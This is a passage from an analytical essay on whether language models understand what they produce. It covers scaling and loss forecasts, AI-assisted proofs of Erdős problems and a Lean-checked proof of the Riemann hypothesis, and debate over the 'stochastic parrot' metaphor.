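| Qwen3, before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3, after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3, after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the advantage of size on the familiar experiments but left most of it on the new ones. The eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly differed by at most 0.028 on the familiar experiments and by 0.244 on the new ones. Someone who tested them only on the familiar experiments would have concluded that a small model can replace a large one.

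The fine-tuned models used what a participant had seen and been told, not only patterns in the participant's earlier choices. When Oh and Gobet replaced that information with placeholders such as "a shape", the predictions became worse than chance. They do not present the models as theories of how people think, because predicting a choice does not explain the process behind it. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 54 models take adapted versions of 13 psychological tests themselves. The models often showed the same effects as people but made different errors, and larger models were not consistently more like people.

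### Why a loss forecast leaves understanding open

The best case for inferring ability from loss is a regularity that Lourie and colleagues rely on. Models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities, whatever their size or design. An accurate forecast of loss would therefore also predict ability, but only if someone had already tested a model with that loss. If no model has reached that loss, the regularity implies that models reaching it will have similar abilities, but not what those abilities will be. The regularity also fails when the data change, so Lourie and colleagues limit their method to questions about model design.

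Loss is also an average over all the text, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found that averaging discards information that helps predict performance on particular tasks. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss then falls by 0.00003, about 1/600 of the typical error of Marin's forecasts. A forecast could therefore be as accurate as Marin's without indicating whether the larger model will have learned the skill.

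Even an exact forecast of how well a model will do a single task would not show how the model does it. The three taxi models chose legal turns about equally well, but only one relied on an accurate map. By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, whether a model understands the streets depends on whether it relies on such a map.

Loss forecasts work because researchers can measure loss at every model size and then check the prediction against the large model. To forecast understanding this way, they would have to measure some piece of sound circuitry in several small models, predict its strength in a larger one, and then look inside that model to check. Trott took the first of these steps for one very simple component by measuring attention to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, the largest with 410 million parameters.

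## Research mathematics in 2026 and the pastiche explanation

A forecast of a larger model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. In 2026, language models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proof that nobody had written before is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the pastiche explanation, in which outputs reuse stretches of training text. It can be compatible with the weak version, in which outputs recombine known ideas, depending on what specialists find new in the proof.

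### From old solutions to new ones

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president of OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Mathematicians soon pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print, and Weil deleted his post. According to The Star's *Does AI create new ideas, or just repeat old ones?*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems, still found the search useful because one of the papers was in German and he would never have found it on his own. The episode shows why it is hard to refute the pastiche explanation with new theorems, since a problem can stay on a list of open problems after somebody has published the solution.

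In January 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro on an Erdős problem that really was unsolved. When its proof did not do quite what they wanted, they pushed the model in a new direction, then checked the result with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. Experts noticed that the proof was close to earlier human work. The mathematician Terence Tao said that its methods were widely known, and that mathematicians had agreed on how to interpret the problem only about a month earlier, which might explain why nobody had solved it. The system reminded him of a clever student who has memorised everything for the test, with so much background knowledge "that it can fake actual understanding".

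Tao was in a good position to judge that the methods were familiar. But a system that uses familiar methods can still understand them, as can a doctor who relies on textbook medicine. Bloom said he would have advised a graduate student with the same proof to send it to a journal. He had seen no evidence that AI could produce ideas that humans could not, and did not expect any soon.

The organisers of First Proof, a February challenge, made copying much less likely by choosing ten research questions whose answers existed only in unpublished work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that AI models, with varying amounts of human help, solved more than half of them. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in May it was still unclear whether some submitted solutions were right. Even a few correct answers are hard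 to reconcile with the strong version of the pastiche explanation.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The prime numbers are one example, and 4, 6 and 9 are another. Erdős posed problem 1196 about such sets in 1966, and it remained unsolved for 60 years. In April 2026 Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem statement to GPT-5.4 Pro. The model produced a correct proof less than a page long.

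Earlier attempts had begun by restating the problem in terms of probability theory. According to Castelvecchi, the model kept the original terms, but Tao noticed that its proof still implicitly connects whole numbers with probability. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) attributes the probabilistic version to Erdős himself, but also reports that people, unlike the model, had started from it.

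Jared Lichtman of Stanford University compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". He also called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called the result "reasonably interesting".

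Lichtman's comparison to a new chess opening explains how a proof can surprise specialists and still fit the weak version of the pastiche explanation, since a new opening consists of moves that every player knows. The proof is harder to fit to Marcus's picture of a system that produces B after A because its training text did. In the literature on this problem, the usual next step was to restate it in terms of probability, and the proof did not take that step.

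### The unit distance conjecture

This conjecture is about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. Rescaling the grid so that a more common distance equals 1 gives more pairs. Erdős thought that the maximum was about *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a positive constant. The exponent slowly falls toward 1 as *n* grows, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

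In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by finding arrangements with more pairs. It used algebraic number theory, a field with no obvious connection to points in a plane. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) explains that most mathematicians believed the conjecture and so had tried to prove it. An expert in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no such expert had a reason to look. Arul Shankar, a number theorist quoted in OpenAI's announcement, said that the proof showed AI models "having original ingenious ideas". The two assessments are compatible if seeing that a known technique applies somewhere unexpected can count as an original idea.

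### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its non-trivial zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Classical results had placed the zeros within 1/2 of the line on either side. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already reduced that distance to 3/8.

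On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. He had made the proof with an unreleased Claude model, and he released a four-page note with it but no paper. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

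The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026) describes the checks in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Two tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which rules out a proof of an easier statement. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, so a bug in one program could not have let an error through.

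Specialists can say less about what is new in the proof. On a first look, Tao thought it drew on much of the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry, two large areas of modern mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This fits the weak version, but knowing which existing mathematics the proof uses does not settle whether it also contains a new idea.

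Marcus himself called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. He added that the result was not necessarily technically innovative. That caution is fair while so few people have been able to study the argument, but for the same reason nobody can yet rule out innovation. Alpöge gave the model a large share of the credit in a remark quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026): "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

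In the spring, Tao described AI's record in mathematics as scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures", so the published results could have come from problems that happened to suit the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that this cannot explain the Riemann hypothesis result, because people had named it for decades as the one to watch for.

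### What the weak version would exclude

The best argument for the weak version is that models have so far shown little ability to build new theory. *Schneier on Security* divided the results before November into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, for instance, was quick to check but hard to find among a huge number of possibilities. None of these results required an extensive new theory. François Charton of Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, told *Physics World* in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". Najib Idrissi, a mathematician who uses language models a great deal, wrote in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he had seen little evidence of it by October (Idrissi, 2026).

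But if using known techniques on an open problem counts as pastiche, so does much of the human mathematics that journals publish. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to help prove that a popular optimisation method from 1983 always converges. Ryu did not consider the proof especially creative, but thought that a top journal in his field would have published it even without the AI component. Schneier on Security also accepts that choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection are forms of creativity.

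The weak version excludes nothing unless it sets a minimum size for the recombined pieces. If a piece can be a single rule of inference, every Lean proof fits the weak version, because every Lean proof is a chain of known rules. The strong version had the same problem when the reused stretches of text could be as short as a word.

If the pieces are techniques that specialists can name, the weak version rules out a proof whose central technique is missing from the earlier literature. The proof of Problem 1196 comes close to this limit. It surprised specialists, but they described an overlooked route rather than a new tool. The Riemann proof might cross the limit or fall well short of it.

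A more generous reading is that models can invent techniques but not new theories. According to Physics World, mathematicians recognise a good theory because it turns up naturally in different branches of the subject and other people build it into their own work. That can take years, so if a model produced an important theory in 2026, mathematicians might not be able to confirm its importance until much later.

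It can also be hard to tell whose idea a result was. Five mathematicians wanted to know how large a certain quantity could get for shuffles of a deck of cards. A colleague at Google DeepMind ran the problem overnight on AlphaEvolve, a system in which the language model Gemini writes programs and an evolutionary procedure improves them. When the number of cards was a power of 2, one program shrank to about five lines. The mathematicians worked out what it was doing and discovered that certain sets of shuffles form high-dimensional cubes, a structure that had gone unnoticed for 50 years. Nobody had asked about cubes, and the mathematicians recognised the pattern in the program's output without the system pointing it out.

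The claim has become more modest. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalled in May 2026 that a year earlier people had thought language models might never go beyond their training data. By the autumn, the sceptics' main point was that models do not build theories. That may be true, but few human mathematicians build theories either, and nobody concludes that the rest do not understand mathematics.

### What the parrot metaphor claims

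Emily Bender restated the meaning of "stochastic parrot" in a June 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum. AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* summarizes her as saying that the phrase describes language models that generate text, which produce fluent patterns of language without understanding what they mean, and that she never meant it as a label for all AI or as an insult. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* also quotes her as saying that the phrase makes vivid "the notion that these systems are not understanding".

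The restriction to language models matters to Bender because she does not think "artificial intelligence" names a single kind of thing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) lists programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and transcribe speech, and argues that grouping them with language models is a form of marketing. On her view, success in one of them is no evidence about another. Margaret Mitchell, Bender's co-author on the 2021 paper, called her 2026 essay *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. That title is consistent with the paper, which applied the label only to language models.

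The original passage denies that a model's text rests on a model of the world. Salvaggio reads this as a claim about the text, not about everything inside the system. He does not think tools change much. A chatbot that looks up whether a train has left can give a more useful answer, but it receives the train's status as more text. In his own version of the metaphor, the systems write fluently without informed intention or accountability.

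New theorems don't refute most of this argument. A Lean checker verifies a proof by its form alone, without using any concept of a prime number. A system with access only to form should therefore be able to go further in mathematics than in any other subject, and a correct proof cannot show that the system that produced it had access to anything more. The theorems do undermine a prediction that many readers drew from the stochastic parrot metaphor, that a system without meaning would soon run out of useful things to write. If a stochastic parrot can prove the Riemann hypothesis, we can infer little from the label about what such a system can do.

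Aaronson used the phrase ironically in the title of his post about the Riemann proof. He then had to add a note, because people on social media were scolding him for applying such a demeaning term to systems that had just proved the theorem.

### Whether people understand the proof

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the best-known advocates of Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Much of the difficulty is the proof's length. Alpöge first said he had not released a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and said the proof was about 60,000 pages long, most of which he expected to be unnecessary. The larger figure was still circulating in December, for example in *What does AI’s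 proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026).

On the day the proof was announced, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. The certification a day later answered the objection about correctness as well as anyone could, or nearly so. The objection about responsibility is close to Salvaggio's reading of the parrot metaphor.

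De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs are special because a mathematician can, in principle, go through one alone and have reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone else. They conclude that a proof ought to be intelligible and shareable, and that a formal proof nobody can follow does not serve this purpose. But as they partly concede, a mathematician who accepts a long published proof in someone else's field is already trusting the referees. Several independent checkers are probably more reliable than a few tired referees. The argument better explains why mathematicians want proofs than why anyone should doubt this theorem.

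Idrissi makes the point without redefining proof. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be glad to know the answer, and the knowledge could be enormously valuable. But he would consider the work unfinished if he still did not see why the answer was true. Tao similarly wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting proofs, which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

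Some AI proofs are easy to read. Specialists enjoyed reading the one-page proof of problem 1196. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how well people had digested them. The result on the Euler equations, which describe the flow of an ideal fluid, had a readable proof and a version in Lean. The Riemann proof ranked last.

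However, a readable text beside the code does not necessarily explain it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe ordinary fluids. They showed that the result's Lean proof did not match its written proof, so the successful check of the Lean proof did not establish that the written argument was sound.

### Whether the model understands the proof

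If people struggle to follow a model's proof, that is not evidence about the model. Many readers cannot follow Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, and this does not count against Wiles. The length of a model's proof is not conclusive either, since an excellent mathematician with no concern for readers might also leave in thousands of unnecessary steps.

Passing the Lean check is weaker evidence of understanding than it might seem, because the check can filter out a model's mistakes. A model that writes ten bad arguments for every good one can still end up with a flawless proof if Lean rejects the bad ones, even though the model's own judgement was often wrong.

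But Lean can only reject invalid steps, not identify which valid ones are useful. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten valid moves at each step and only one that leads toward the theorem. Lean would accept all ten, so a blind search would face 10²⁰ sequences, and real proofs take far more steps with far more possible moves. Something has to pick out the promising moves. Alpöge did some of this in the Riemann proof, but for problem 1196 Price gave the model only the question.

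The model's behaviour on problem 1196 makes it plausible that sound circuitry produced the proof, since the problem was new and the usual approach would not have led to that proof. No one appears to have traced the features and circuits behind any of these proofs, the way Lindsey and colleagues did for a diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Mathematicians who work with the models describe an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich says that no trained person would make so many basic errors while also coming up with subtle, original and correct ideas. Idrissi finds that models write paragraphs that look reasonable individually but lead nowhere, and that they explain elementary details at length but mention the key point only in passing. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, this could be an understanding with considerable depth and a weak hold. It could also mean that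 the models have sound circuitry for finding arguments and much worse circuitry for judging which parts matter.

### Why these results say little about size

The systems that produced these proofs differ from small models in much more than the number of parameters, and they also differ from one another. The proofs alone therefore don't show that large models can do something small ones cannot.

| Result | System | What people did |
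|---|---|---|
| Convergence of an optimisation method | ChatGPT | Ryu checked each attempt and fed the correct parts back over several days |
| Cubes in sets of shuffles | AlphaEvolve | Mathematicians posed another question and recognised the pattern |
| Erdős problem, January | GPT-5.2 Pro | Barreto and Price redirected the model |
| Erdős problem 1196 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Price supplied the problem statement |
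| Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased Claude model | Alpöge guided the work for months |

All of them had later training in reasoning, which developers began to emphasise in 2024. Such a model can spend hours on one problem. AlphaEvolve also runs and compares many programs. Some systems divide the work among several agents, and Google's Aletheia, for example, includes a separate module that checks proofs. The companies have not published parameter counts, so nobody outside them can plot these abilities against size.

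The pace of progress also suggests that size was not the only factor. In May 2026 Castelvecchi reported that AI proofs ran to at most three or four pages, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that 100 pages were beyond his company's models. The Riemann proof appeared six months later. The models improved in that time, but Alpöge also worked with Claude for months and had a checker that made it safe to build on earlier steps. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt each.

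A checker also lets a small model make up for some of the difference in size by making more attempts. If a large model finds a needed step in one attempt out of 10 and a small model in one out of 1,000, the small model needs about 100 times as many attempts, and Lean rejects the failed attempts from both. But extra attempts would not help if the small model never learned the relevant number theory, as Huang and colleagues' theory would predict for a subject so rare in ordinary text.

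No one appears to have run the experiment needed to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers would give several sizes of one model family the same later training, tools and reasoning time, then set them the same open problems without human guidance. Problem 1196 would be suitable only for models whose training text dates from before April 2026, because the solution is now public and a newer model could have memorised it.
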